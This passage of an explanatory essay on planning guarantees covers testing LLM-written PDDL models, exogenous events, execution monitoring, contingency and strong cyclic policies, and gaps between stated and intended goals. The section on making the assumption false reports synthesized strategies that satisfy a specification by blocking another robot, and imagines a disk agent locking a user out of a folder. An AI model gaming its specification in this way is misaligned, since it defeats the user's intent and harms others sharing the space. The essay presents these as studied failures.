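2. They plan in the reference model and run the plan in the generated one. A failure shows that the generated model rules out something that works, or gets its result wrong.

The forward test checks for violations of soundness, and the reverse test for violations of completeness. Suppose a generated model of the disk omits the condition that the cache must not be locked. Every reference plan still runs in it, so it passes the reverse test, but it fails the forward test if a plan deletes a locked cache. A model with the unnecessary condition that disk use must be high passes the forward test, but fails the reverse test because a reference plan that deletes the cache from a half-empty disk can't run in it.

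Huang and colleagues found that the generated models consistently did better on the reverse test. This suggests that the language models left out necessary conditions, the more dangerous error for someone who wants to execute the plans, more often than they added unnecessary ones.

Passing both tests does not prove that the models are equivalent, because each test problem checks only one plan. If no problem includes a locked cache, the tests will not reveal the missing condition. The method also needs a reference model, and a user who already had one would not need to generate another. Outside a benchmark, the user has to run the plans in a simulator or in the real world instead.

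Errors in the initial state can be just as damaging. In Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, language models wrote PDDL files for a building whose room connections they could not see. Some received hints, for example that one room lies to the west of another 83% of the time. When told to fill in missing information, the models treated these hints almost as facts and wrote the connections into the file. The resulting plans were valid according to the file, but the simulator sometimes rejected a move because the connection did not exist. An ordinary PDDL problem file cannot represent the 83% probability, but a robustness calculation could use it as a weight. Accurate hints reduced calls to the language model by about 40% compared with planning only from observations. The experiment did not include inaccurate hints.

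## What remains of the guarantee when something else changes the world?

Suppose again that the disk is at 92%, with two files of 4% each and an archive tool that writes to tape. The user wants low disk use and a backup of the paper, and the agent follows the valid plan delete(cache), archive(paper). The deletion lowers disk use to 88%. While the tape is running, a browser saves a download that takes up 5%, so the disk is at 93% when the agent finishes. Both actions had exactly the effects that the action model lists, so an agent that only checks for failed actions would report success.

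The download is an exogenous event, which the transfer result rules out by assuming a static world. Early researchers knew this was a restriction. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described the field's plans up to then as linear sequences of actions for single robots in static environments, and suspected that people would one day call them simple.

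Longer plans give outside events more chances to ruin them. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of such an event, a plan of n steps avoids them all with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 steps and just under half for 69. The 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote would avoid them about once in 35 million attempts. For a 50-step plan to have a 95% chance of avoiding them, the risk per step can be at most about 0.1%.

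These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps are disturbed independently. Suppose instead that a maintenance job runs on one day in a hundred and disturbs every step the agent takes that day. Each step still has a 1% chance of being disturbed, but a 50-step plan that fits into one day runs undisturbed 99% of the time.

### Checking whether the rest of the plan still works

Many events do a plan no harm, and an agent that can tell which ones matter does not have to start again after each of them. Shakey's execution monitor, PLANEX, had this ability. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, designed it to carry out only the part of a plan that the task still requires. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe the data structure behind it, which they call a triangle table. The table records where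 each step's preconditions come from. For the goal { low-disk, backup(paper) } and the plan archive(paper), delete(paper), it looks like this, leaving out effects that nothing later in the plan needs:

| | From the initial state | From archive(paper) | From delete(paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive(paper) needs | present(paper) | | |
| delete(paper) needs | present(paper) | | |
| The goal needs | | backup(paper) | low-disk |

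The table shows the kernel of each step, which is what must be true before that step for the rest of the plan to work. The kernel consists of the conditions in the step's row and all rows below it, in the columns to the left of the step's own column. The kernel of archive(paper) is present(paper). The kernel of delete(paper) is present(paper) and backup(paper). After the last step, the kernel is the goal.

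PLANEX looks for the latest kernel that is true in the current state and continues from there. On the disk, this has the following results:

- If the tape jams and the archive step does nothing, only the first kernel is true, and the agent archives the paper again.
- If another program has already backed up the paper, the second kernel is true at the start, and the agent goes straight to the deletion.
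- If the user deletes the cache while the tape is running, disk use becomes low. The last kernel is then true as soon as the backup is finished, so the agent stops and the paper stays on the disk.
- If a download fills the disk after the agent has deleted the paper, no kernel is true, and the agent needs a new plan, such as deleting the cache.

The 1972 version also replaces the names in a plan with parameters, which makes it more flexible. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that plans to push a particular box under a window, climb onto it and close the window. On the way it finds a different box already under the window. Since the stored plan asks only for some box there, the kernel for climbing is true with the new box in place of the old one, and the robot carries on. (Shakey could not actually close windows.)

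If a kernel is true, the remaining steps are applicable and will reach the goal, provided that nothing else interferes from now on. This is the soundness theorem with the current state as the initial state. Monitoring cannot prevent an event that ruins the plan, but it lets the agent notice one before taking further steps that are wasted or make matters worse. It also requires the agent to observe the fluents in the kernels. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) assumes that information about the world reaches the monitor already in the form of predicates, which leaves open how a robot gets from a camera image to a fluent.

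*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that may use a learned model's guesses to discard candidate plans, but commits to a plan only if facts it has confirmed in the environment support it. If check i gives a wrong answer with probability at most εᵢ, the chosen plan is feasible with probability at least 1 − Σεᵢ. For five checks with an error rate of 1% each, this probability is at least 95%. The proof assumes that a plan is feasible if all the confirmed facts are correct when the agent commits to it. This assumption is false on a disk that other programs write to, because a fact can be correct at that moment and wrong two steps later.

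### Planning again

When no kernel is true, the agent can pass the current state to the planner as a new initial state. This is such a natural remedy that it's easy to overlook how much it takes for granted. Suppose that

1. the planner is sound and complete, and the action model is right about the agent's own actions;
2. the agent can observe the whole state after every step;
3. a plan exists from every state that the agent or an event can bring about;
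4. nothing changes while the planner is computing;
5. sooner or later there is a stretch without events that is at least as long as the longest plan the planner ever returns.

Then the agent reaches the goal, because when the quiet stretch begins it either has a plan that still works or makes a new one, and it finishes that plan before the stretch ends.

Under these conditions, replanning is very effective. With a 1% risk per step and plans of 50 steps, each attempt succeeds about 61% of the time, so ten attempts all fail about once in 11,000 cases.

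Condition 3 requires that there are no dead ends, but the disk has several. If another program deletes the paper before the agent has archived it, no sequence of actions can produce the backup. If one download arrives after the agent has deleted the cache and another after it has deleted the paper, the disk is full and the agent has nothing left to delete. The best an agent can do is stay away from dead ends. For the goal of low disk use and a backup, archive(paper) followed by delete(cache) is a valid plan, and so is the reverse order, which has the same length. Deleting the cache first leaves the paper without a backup for one step longer, but the classical definitions give a planner no reason to prefer archiving first.

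*Interleaving Execution and Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, 2003) gives a guarantee that allows for dead ends. The agent alternates between planning and acting in a world it can only partly observe, where actions have several possible outcomes. The process always ends, either at the goal or when finding a plan is no longer possible. For the user this is much weaker than completeness, because an agent that acts before it has a whole plan can cause the dead end through its own actions.

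Replanning also takes time, and much of it may be unnecessary. Muise (2014) wrote a doctoral thesis on agents that recognise which changes are irrelevant to reaching the goal, and so replan only when necessary.

### Preparing for what might happen

An agent can also plan for bad luck in advance. *Planning for Contingencies* gives the example of someone who trusts a sunny forecast and leaves the umbrella at home. If it then rains, the person can replan but doesn't have the umbrella. Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, builds contingency plans, which specify different actions for different circumstances.

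In one example, the planner Cassandra has to get a coin to lie heads up. The agent tosses the coin and, if it lands tails up, turns it over. Turning it over would spoil the plan if it had landed heads up, so Cassandra labels each step with the contingencies in which the agent must carry it out and those in which the agent must not. It also inserts an explicit decision step, and plans for the agent to look at the coin first, because the agent can't choose the right branch otherwise.

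A contingency plan that passes these tests reaches the goal in every contingency the model lists. Cassandra assumes that the modeller knows all sources of uncertainty and all their possible outcomes. Pryor and Collins say that it doesn't handle exogenous events, except those that the modeller can describe as ignorance about the initial state. For example, the size of a download already in the queue when the agent starts can be an unknown initial condition, but Cassandra can't represent a download that somebody may start at any time during execution. Each independent source of uncertainty added to the model also multiplies the number of contingencies. Ten sources with two outcomes each give 1,024, and Pryor and Collins describe even their own implementation as too slow for practical use.

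### Three ways to count on luck

A policy goes further than a contingency plan by assigning an action to each state it covers. The agent observes the current state and takes the action assigned to it. In a nondeterministic model, an action can lead to any of several next states. Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, mentions road closures as one reason to use such models. The modeller treats the exogenous event as a possible outcome of whatever action is under way.

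*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of solution. A policy is a weak solution if at least one possible execution reaches the goal, and a strong solution if every possible execution does. It is a strong cyclic solution if, whatever has happened so far, the agent still has a chance of reaching the goal and can stop only there.

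Nau illustrates the difference with a robot that has to get from location 1 to location 4. It can take a direct route, which either works or leaves it at location 1. It can also go by way of location 2. From there it heads for location 3 but may end up at location 5 instead, and from both 3 and 5 it can reach location 4 without fail. Three policies are:

| Policy | What can go wrong | Kind of solution |
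|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 4 | The robot ends up at 5, where the policy has no instruction | weak |
| The same, and 5 → 4 | Nothing that the model lists | strong |
| 1 → 4 directly | The robot stays at 1 and tries again, possibly forever | strong cyclic |

A planner can find the strong solution by working backwards from the goal. In each round it adds the states in which some action leads only to states it has already solved. The first round adds locations 3 and 5. The second adds location 2, because both outcomes of the move from there are solved. The third adds location 1, by way of location 2. The direct route from 1 to 4 does not qualify in the first two rounds, because one of its outcomes is location 1 itself.

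Induction on the rounds shows that, from any state added in round k, the agent reaches the goal in at most k actions, whatever the outcomes. If the set of solved states stops growing before it includes the initial state, every action applicable in an unsolved state has at least one outcome that is also unsolved. Bad luck can then keep the agent from the goal forever, so no strong solution exists. The procedure is therefore sound and complete for strong solutions. Cimatti and colleagues prove the corresponding results for their algorithms, covering all three kinds of solution.

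Often there is no strong solution. Helmert and Nebel, in *AI Planning*, give the example of hitting a coconut to break it. A blow may have no effect, so no policy can guarantee an open coconut after a fixed number of blows. The sensible policy is to keep hitting, which is strong cyclic.

A strong cyclic solution needs a fairness assumption to guarantee the goal. In Nau's wording, an execution is fair if the agent does not stay in a cycle forever when a transition leads out of it. One way to justify this assumption is to suppose, as Helmert and Nebel do, that every outcome in the model has a probability greater than zero. If each outcome has probability at least p, and from every state the policy can reach, some series of at most n outcomes leads to the goal, then the agent reaches the goal within any n steps with probability at least pⁿ. After kn steps, the probability that it has not reached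 the goal is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. If the direct route works half the time, the robot is still at location 1 after ten attempts in only one case out of 1,024, although the policy sets no limit on the number of attempts.

Whether fairness is a reasonable assumption depends on why an attempt fails. It is reasonable for the coconut, because repeated blows weaken it. But if somebody has permanently closed the direct road, the robot with the third policy will keep trying it forever, even though the detour through location 2 would take only three moves. The robot gripper with a permanent fault has the same problem. Fairness is even harder to justify when another agent determines the outcomes. If a program downloads a new file whenever it finds free space, the disk agent's failures aren't due to chance, so it cannot succeed just by trying again.

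Treating exogenous events as outcomes also makes solutions scarcer. If a download may follow any deletion, the goal of low disk use has only a weak solution on the disk with two files, because downloads can offset both deletions. If the modeller adds a permanent power failure as a possible outcome of every action, no strong or strong cyclic solution exists for any goal that does not already hold. The modeller has to leave the power failure out to get a useful answer. The static-world assumption then becomes an assumption that only the modelled events happen. This is often far more plausible, but nobody can prove it from the model.

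### If the environment behaves like this, the goal is reached

Some assumption about the environment is unavoidable, so it makes sense to write it down. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) expresses such assumptions in linear temporal logic, which describes whole sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the disk, an assumption might be that there is always eventually an hour without downloads. The aim is to find a strategy for the agent that achieves the goal γ whenever the environment satisfies the assumption ω.

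They treat the environment as a second player with its own strategy, and accept a statement ω as an assumption about it only if the environment has at least one strategy that makes ω true whatever the agent does. "The user eventually stops downloading" qualifies, because the user can stop regardless of what the agent does, but "The agent eventually archives the paper" does not, because the agent may decide not to. Without this condition, there could be no environment strategy that satisfies the assumption, and then every strategy for the agent would achieve every goal.

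An agent's strategy solves the problem if it achieves γ against every environment strategy that guarantees ω. This definition covers the earlier kinds of planning. Strong planning assumes nothing about the environment beyond the action model. Strong cyclic planning also assumes that if the agent tries an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often. The environment can guarantee this by cycling through the outcomes, so the assumption is legitimate.

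Requiring a strategy to make the implication "if ω then γ" true in every execution would be simpler, but Aminof and colleagues show that it is stricter than requiring γ only against environments that guarantee ω. Suppose the environment first decides whether to ring a bell, and the agent then decides whether to press a button. The assumption ω is that if the bell rings, the agent presses the button. The environment can guarantee this only by not ringing, since it doesn't control the button. The goal γ is that if the bell rings, the agent does not press the button. Every strategy achieves this goal against an environment that never rings. But a strategy of pressing the button whenever the bell rings violates the implication, because in an execution where the bell rings, the assumption is true and the goal is false.

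The difference does not affect whether a solution exists. If any strategy achieves the goal under the assumption, then some strategy makes the implication true, so a planner can search for a strategy of the second kind. The search can take doubly exponential time in the size of the assumption and the goal, which makes it much harder in the worst case than classical planning.

### Making the assumption false

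An agent that has to satisfy "if the environment does its part, the goal is reached" can succeed by preventing the environment from doing its part, because an implication is true if its first part is false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that standard tools regularly produce such strategies.

One example is a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. A robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again without running into a second robot. If the second robot stayed in the middle forever, the first could never get through, so the specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners.

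The first robot could cross without blocking the second by waiting until the second has moved on, and could later do the same on the way back. Given this specification, however, the synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has gone up, then moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever. That corner is one of the second robot's destinations, so the second robot can no longer visit it. This makes the assumption false and the implication true, so the strategy satisfies the specification even though the first robot never reaches its own two corners again.

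The assumption in the maze would fail Aminof and colleagues' test, because the second robot can't guarantee its visits if the first blocks it. Their definition rules out the problem in advance, but it also rules out many natural assumptions about others who share a space with the agent. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the agent's strategy instead. They require the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite sequence of moves that can occur under it, the environment can still continue in a way that fulfils its assumption. Parking in the lower left corner violates this requirement as soon as the robot arrives.

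The requirement cannot be checked from a single execution, because it concerns what the environment could still have done. Adding another condition to the goal therefore cannot express it, so Majumdar and colleagues had to change the algorithm. In their experiments on mazes of various sizes, the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. For a maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, it found one with 64 states in 21 seconds, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and needed 5,799 states for a strategy that respects the other robot. Blocking is evidently much easier than cooperating, which may partly explain why an algorithm that is not required to avoid blocking finds it first. Their only other tests were three benchmarks with nothing of the kind to block, so the experiments do not indicate how common the problem is elsewhere.

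The requirement leaves the environment some way to continue, but this helps only if the environment can use whichever way remains. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the second robot might have to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. If the new strategy closes off that route and keeps only the direct one open, the second robot is stuck.

An agent might be asked to keep disk use low as long as the user empties the download folder every day. It could satisfy this task by locking the user out of the folder. A non-conflicting strategy could not lock the user out, provided that the model includes the lock's effect on the user.

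### Reacting instead of planning

In the 1980s some researchers concluded that the whole effort was misdirected. One was David Chapman, who had proved TWEAK correct and had also shown how hard planning can be. With Philip Agre he wrote Pengi (1987), a program that plays a video game in which bees pursue a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The bees move unpredictably, so any long plan would soon be out of date. Pengi makes no plans and doesn't predict future states. At each moment it picks out the few things that matter, such as the bee chasing it, and chooses an action by fixed rules. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots on similar principles. Simple layers of control connected their sensors to their motors. One layer avoided obstacles, for example, and another made the robot wander. He argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot does better to use the world as its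 own model than to maintain a description of it.

The argument fits the survival figures for long plans. A prediction 50 steps ahead is right only if nothing goes wrong in those 50 steps. An agent that chooses each action from a fresh observation does not depend on such a prediction, because it has no plan that an event could invalidate.

Matthew Ginsberg replied for the planners in 1989 that a complete set of reactions can be impractically large, because it has to specify an action for every state the agent might meet. With n fluents there are 2ⁿ states, and even if the agent has only two actions, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ policies. A description of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them, so most policies need a description of about 2ⁿ bits. For 20 fluents that is about a million bits, and for 60 it is more than 10¹⁸. A planner avoids this by working out what to do only for the states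 that come up. Chapman answered that the calculation is about arbitrary policies, while real tasks have structure that a small set of rules can exploit. Both seem right, and whether a small set of rules is enough for a particular task depends on how much structure the task has. The counting argument also applies to the strong and strong cyclic policies above, which is why Cimatti and colleagues store sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them.

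A reactive agent can also reach a dead end, where reacting well no longer helps. A disk agent with the rule "if disk use is high, delete a file" copes with a surprise download at once, but it may delete the paper before anything has backed it up. Its designer can add the rule "archive a file before deleting it", but then the designer has looked ahead for the agent, and would again need a model to check that the rules cover every case.

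Seen this way, planning researchers and their critics disagreed mainly about who should look ahead, and when. A strong solution is a set of reactions, so an agent following it looks at the current state and takes the prescribed action without predicting anything. It also comes with a proof that these reactions lead to the goal under every event in the model. Pengi had no such proof and did not need one to play a video game.

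## Why can a correct plan bring about an end the user did not want?

Suppose now that nothing goes wrong. The action model is true of the disk, no other program writes to it, and the agent carries out every step exactly as planned. The user asks for low disk use, and neither file has a backup. The seven valid plans with at most two steps treat the files differently:

| Valid plan | Paper still on the disk | Some copy of the paper left | Cache still on the disk |
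|---|---|---|---|
| delete(paper) | no | no | yes |
| delete(cache) | yes | yes | no |
| delete(paper), delete(cache) | no | no | no |
| delete(cache), delete(paper) | no | no | no |
| delete(cache), archive(paper) | yes | yes | no |
| archive(paper), delete(paper) | no | yes | yes |
| archive(paper), delete(cache) | yes | yes | no |

Three of the seven plans destroy the only copy of the paper. A sound and complete planner may return any of them, and even an optimal one may return delete(paper). The user can lose the paper this way even if the planner has no bugs, the model is accurate and no outside event interferes.

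This worry is older than planning research. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes. Its owner wishes for £200, and soon an official from his son's factory brings him £200 as consolation because the machinery has killed his son. In planning terms, the final state satisfies the stated goal. Wiener expected something similar from real machines, such as a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner. He wrote that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast or too irrevocably for people to step in had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Deleting the only copy of a file is an example of such an irrevocable action.

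### Stated and intended goals

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) expresses the problem in the notation of classical planning. Let G be the stated goal and G\* the intended goal, both sets of fluents. For a given action model and initial state, G is misaligned with G\* if some sequence of actions leads to a state that satisfies G but not G\*. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that G ⊆ G\*, so the user has left something out but has not asked for anything unwanted.

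Let G be { low-disk } and G\* be { low-disk, present(paper) }. The plan delete(paper) achieves G but not G\*, so G is misaligned. One such plan is enough to make G misaligned, even if the planner would have returned delete(cache). Misalignment therefore depends on the goals, the model and the initial state, not on the planner.

If G is not misaligned, every plan that achieves G also achieves G\*, so any plan a sound planner returns will achieve what the user wanted. But if G is misaligned, some valid plan achieves G without achieving G\*, and a planner that returns this plan can still be sound and complete.

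Whether a goal is misaligned also depends on what the agent can do. Without the action delete(paper), the agent could lower disk use only by deleting the cache, so a user who wanted low disk use and the paper kept could safely give the goal { low-disk }. Adding the action makes the same goal misaligned. Adding an action never makes a misaligned goal aligned, because the old plans remain valid. A goal that has worked for years can therefore become dangerous when the user upgrades to a more capable agent.

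Taking away an ability can make the request safe again without any change to its wording, for example if somebody write-protects the paper. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) develops this idea. It introduces a measure of how far the final state a person expects can differ from the one the robot reaches, and looks for changes to the environment that keep the difference small.

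The definition also covers users who want something impossible. If a user wants low disk use with both files still in place, the planner should report that no plan exists. But if the request contains only low-disk and omits the condition that both files remain, a sound and complete planner returns a plan, and the agent deletes a file.

### Why users leave things out

Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example is a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the closest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a kitchen cupboard. The robot makes tea with them, which achieves the stated goal, but the user was hoping for good leaves. The user expected the robot to put a ladder next to the cupboard, climb it and fetch the good leaves, and doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

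The user may have forgotten to mention the quality of the leaves, or may never have thought that the robot could use poor ones. Even someone who knows all the relevant facts can miss this, because working out what follows from them is a separate task. A careful person can go through the disk's seven short plans, but nobody can go through all 45 million ways to load a container in a haulage problem.

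The user also didn't say that the robot should make the tea with water. Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that no user ever would, since people can't imagine making tea any other way. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, say more generally that people omit what they consider obvious, unavoidable or not worth mentioning. Stating a condition seems pointless to a user who believes that every possible plan satisfies it, because it appears to rule nothing out.

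That belief can be wrong because the user is mistaken about the agent. Suppose the disk's user thinks that the agent has no permission to delete papers. In the model the user believes in, every plan for low disk use keeps the paper, so { low-disk } is misaligned only in the agent's model. Thinking harder about the goal would help this user little, because careful reasoning from the wrong model leads to the same request.

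The user may care about something that the model has no fluent for. Suppose the paper contains medical records and the backup tapes lie in an office that anyone can enter. The disk model has no fluent for who can read the tapes. Even if all its predictions about its own fluents are right, the planner cannot tell a harmless backup from a breach of confidentiality. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition does not cover this case either, because it assumes that the user and the agent share the same fluents. Somebody would have to add the missing fluent before anyone could write down the intended goal.

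Other users care about how the agent reaches the goal. Tulli and colleagues describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and, not knowing about the metro, expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. An agent that plans a metro journey gets the tourist to the museum without either. Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. Crossing the river is a bottleneck in the tourist's model of the city, so the tourist had no reason to ask for it, but it is not a bottleneck in the agent's model.

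*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) gives an example from a care home. A caregiver wants a robot to bring a resident lunch. The resident is usually in the recreation area at midday, but the rules require residents to eat in their rooms. The goal "lunch delivered" doesn't specify that the resident should be in the room first. The caregiver can fix this by giving the robot two goals in sequence, first to alert the resident and then to deliver the lunch.

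A constraint on how the agent reaches the goal can often be rewritten as a condition on the final state. Suppose the user does not want the agent to use the tape drive, because it is noisy. The modeller can add a fluent tape-used, which archive(paper) makes true and no action makes false, and the user can require it to be false in the final state. Mechergui and Sreedharan rely on this kind of translation to cover constraints on the path. It does not solve the problem, because the user still has to think of the tape drive.

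People also mention things they don't care about. Someone who asks a robot to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor may only want the doctor to have it, in which case a nurse could take it over. In the method from *Distill* (2026), the user lists robot actions and then says whether each action matters in itself or only for its outcome. Requiring an unnecessary action can rule out good plans, but it is less likely to cause someone to lose a file.

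It is often hard to tell why a request is incomplete. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) adopts the same definition of misalignment for language models and gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the customer's checking account, emptying the account and triggering overdraft fees. The customer may have forgotten to mention the card or assumed that the chatbot knew about it, and the bank would see the same request in either case.

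### Two users with the same request

A better planner given the same input cannot close the gap between the stated goal and the intended one. For example, a developer investigating a browser fault needs the cache, so the developer's intended goal is { low-disk, present(cache) }. A writer still working on the paper has the intended goal { low-disk, present(paper) }. Both ask only for low-disk, so the planner receives the same input from each.

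Both users give the planner the same action model, initial state and stated goal, so a deterministic planner gives both the same answer. If the answer is a plan, it leads to a single final state, which would have to contain low-disk, present(paper) and present(cache) to satisfy both users. The certificate for the disk shows that the agent can't reach such a state, so the plan fails at least one user. If the planner returns no plan, it fails both, although delete(paper) would have satisfied the developer and delete(cache) the writer.

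The argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it applies to an optimal planner, one with a machine-checked proof and one with unlimited computing time. It also applies to a planner that chooses at random. If the planner's answer serves the developer with probability p and the writer with probability q, then p + q ≤ 1, because no answer serves both. At least one of them therefore gets what they want no more than half the time.

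The argument assumes that the planner has no further information about the user. A planner could get some by asking the user or by drawing on knowledge of what people usually want. A classical planner ignores the names of the files, but a language model might infer from them that a paper matters more than a cache. If 19 out of 20 users want to keep the paper, a planner that always deletes the cache satisfies those 19 but fails users like the developer, who wants to keep the cache. Its success depends on what most users want, which no proof about the planner covers.

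The two intended goals must also be impossible to achieve together. If the writer would accept a backup on tape, the plan archive(paper), delete(paper) satisfies both users, and it is the only one of the seven short plans that does. An agent that avoided irreversible losses wherever it could might find this plan without knowing which user was asking, which is one reason researchers are interested in constraints on side effects.

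### Do people misstate their objectives in practice?

Much of the evidence concerns rewards. In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns each situation a number, called the reward, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in the field, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward for a simple task. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The participants knew this aim, and those with the ten best agents earned a bonus.

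The participants had to choose only four numbers for the reward, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real task as the best behaviour under the correct reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not express the task in every layout.

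One participant gave the agent 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. With that reward, the best behaviour is to stay at the water and drink until time runs out. The participant had ranked the four situations from worst to best, as 83% of the group did at some point. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, so a small reward it can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one it has to walk to.

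This mistake has no counterpart in classical planning, where a state either satisfies the goal or doesn't and no reward accumulates. In the revised version of *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) cite Booth and colleagues as evidence that people are bad at specifying rewards. They argue that people should find goals much easier to specify, because psychological work suggests that people plan in terms of goals and subgoals. This claim is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than measurement.

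Goals protect users from one kind of false belief. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and cannot act afterwards. Rewards in the paper's framework depend on a state and the action taken in it, so here only pressing a switch can earn a reward. A user who confuses the switches will reward the wrong one. The paper uses this example to prove that sometimes no reward function is right in both the user's model and the agent's. The user could instead give the safe state as a goal, and a sound planner with the right model would press the right switch whatever the user believed.

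The study by Booth and colleagues gives little evidence about how often people leave conditions out of goals, because its participants knew the complete objective and expressed it badly, whereas the tea drinker correctly expresses only part of an objective. It also covered a single task. The drop from 25 to 14 does seem relevant to goals, though, because eleven people submitted a specification that was right in the easy layouts and wrong in the hardest one. Someone who has asked for low disk use on many disks without trouble is in a similar position the first time a disk holds a paper with no backup.

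Direct evidence about goals is more limited. Porfirio and colleagues had 32 people program a robot by stating goals, which an off-the-shelf planner turned into actions. Participants wrote better programs when they could see the resulting plan before the robot ran it. This suggests that the goals they wrote without seeing the plan could often have been better.

*The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports a study of what people say when they want help with a physical task. Participants watched a video of a robot at work and wrote how they would ask another person to do the same thing, rather than how they would ask a robot, because addressing a robot might have made them unnaturally explicit. If people are more explicit with robots, how much they leave out depends partly on how capable they think the listener is. Users may then leave more out as agents become better at conversation, even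 if the underlying planner takes requests as literally as before.

*AM-Bench* (2026) compares how AI agents perform on fully specified tasks and on versions with missing or ambiguous information. When the goal was incomplete or ambiguous, the share of tasks that the agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were incomplete or ambiguous, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

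A planner would behave in much the same way. Somebody notices a missing goal because the planner has nothing to plan for, but a missing constraint just gives it a larger set of valid plans to choose from, so nothing in the search signals the omission. The benchmark doesn't show how often real users omit constraints, since its designers chose what to leave out.

### Is the goal the user's job?

One response is that planners were never supposed to guess what people want. A compiler translates the program it receives, including the mistakes, and programmers would not want it to do otherwise. Limiting a planner to the stated problem has advantages too. Researchers can prove a planner sound only because "solves the problem" has a fixed meaning, and a planner that added its own conditions might refuse serious requests, since some users do want the paper gone. The two-user argument seems to support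 this position, because it shows that the planner lacks the information it would need to guess what a user wants.

A planner that returns delete(paper) for the goal { low-disk } has done what its specification requires, so it is reasonable to say the fault is the user's. But the user still loses the paper, and writing a safe goal is harder than it looks. To be safe with any sound planner, the user must make sure that every reachable state that satisfies the stated goal is acceptable. The user therefore has to know what the agent can do, and many people use a planner because they don't want to work this out themselves.

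Even when the model is known, deciding whether a stated goal is misaligned is as hard as planning. Given any planning problem with goal G, we can add a fluent f that is false at the start and that no action makes true, and let the intended goal be G together with f. Every plan for G misses this intended goal, so G is misaligned exactly when a plan for G exists. Conversely, a planner can decide whether a goal is misaligned by checking each condition the user left unstated, searching for a plan that reaches the stated goal with that condition false. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete by Bylander's theorem, so deciding whether a goal is misaligned is too.

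In the disk example, such a check would find delete(paper) immediately. On larger problems, an unsolvability certificate could show that no plan for the stated goal destroys a particular file. The check needs both the agent's model and the intended goal, but usually the planner has only the model and the user has only the intended goal.

Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose before starting the machine is good, but a user who follows it alone does so without the planner's model. Participants in Porfirio and colleagues' study did better when the planner showed them what it was going to do. A user shown delete(paper) would probably object at once, but the same line would be easy to miss in a plan with 1,729 steps.

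## Can a planner be told what it must leave undisturbed?

Before the planner starts, a user who would object to losing the paper can name conditions that the agent must preserve. Weld and Etzioni worked out in 1994 how a classical planner could take such instructions. They modelled their approach on Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which puts protecting people from harm above obeying their orders. Similarly, a request for low disk use should not be enough to justify deleting irreplaceable files.

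They also considered a utility function that ranks all possible states. But the planner would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. With constraints, it can return the first plan that meets them.

### Constraints above and below the goal

The agent must obey a dont-disturb constraint at every step, even if this means refusing the user's request. It has to satisfy a restore constraint only by the end of the plan, and the goal takes priority over the constraint.

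Let s₀, …, sₙ be the states that a plan passes through, and let C be a condition that may contain variables, such as f for any file. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every choice of values for the variables,

C is true in s₀ ⇒ C is true in s₁, …, sₙ.

A plan for the goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every choice of values,

C is true in s₀ ⇒ C is true in sₙ, or G implies ¬C.

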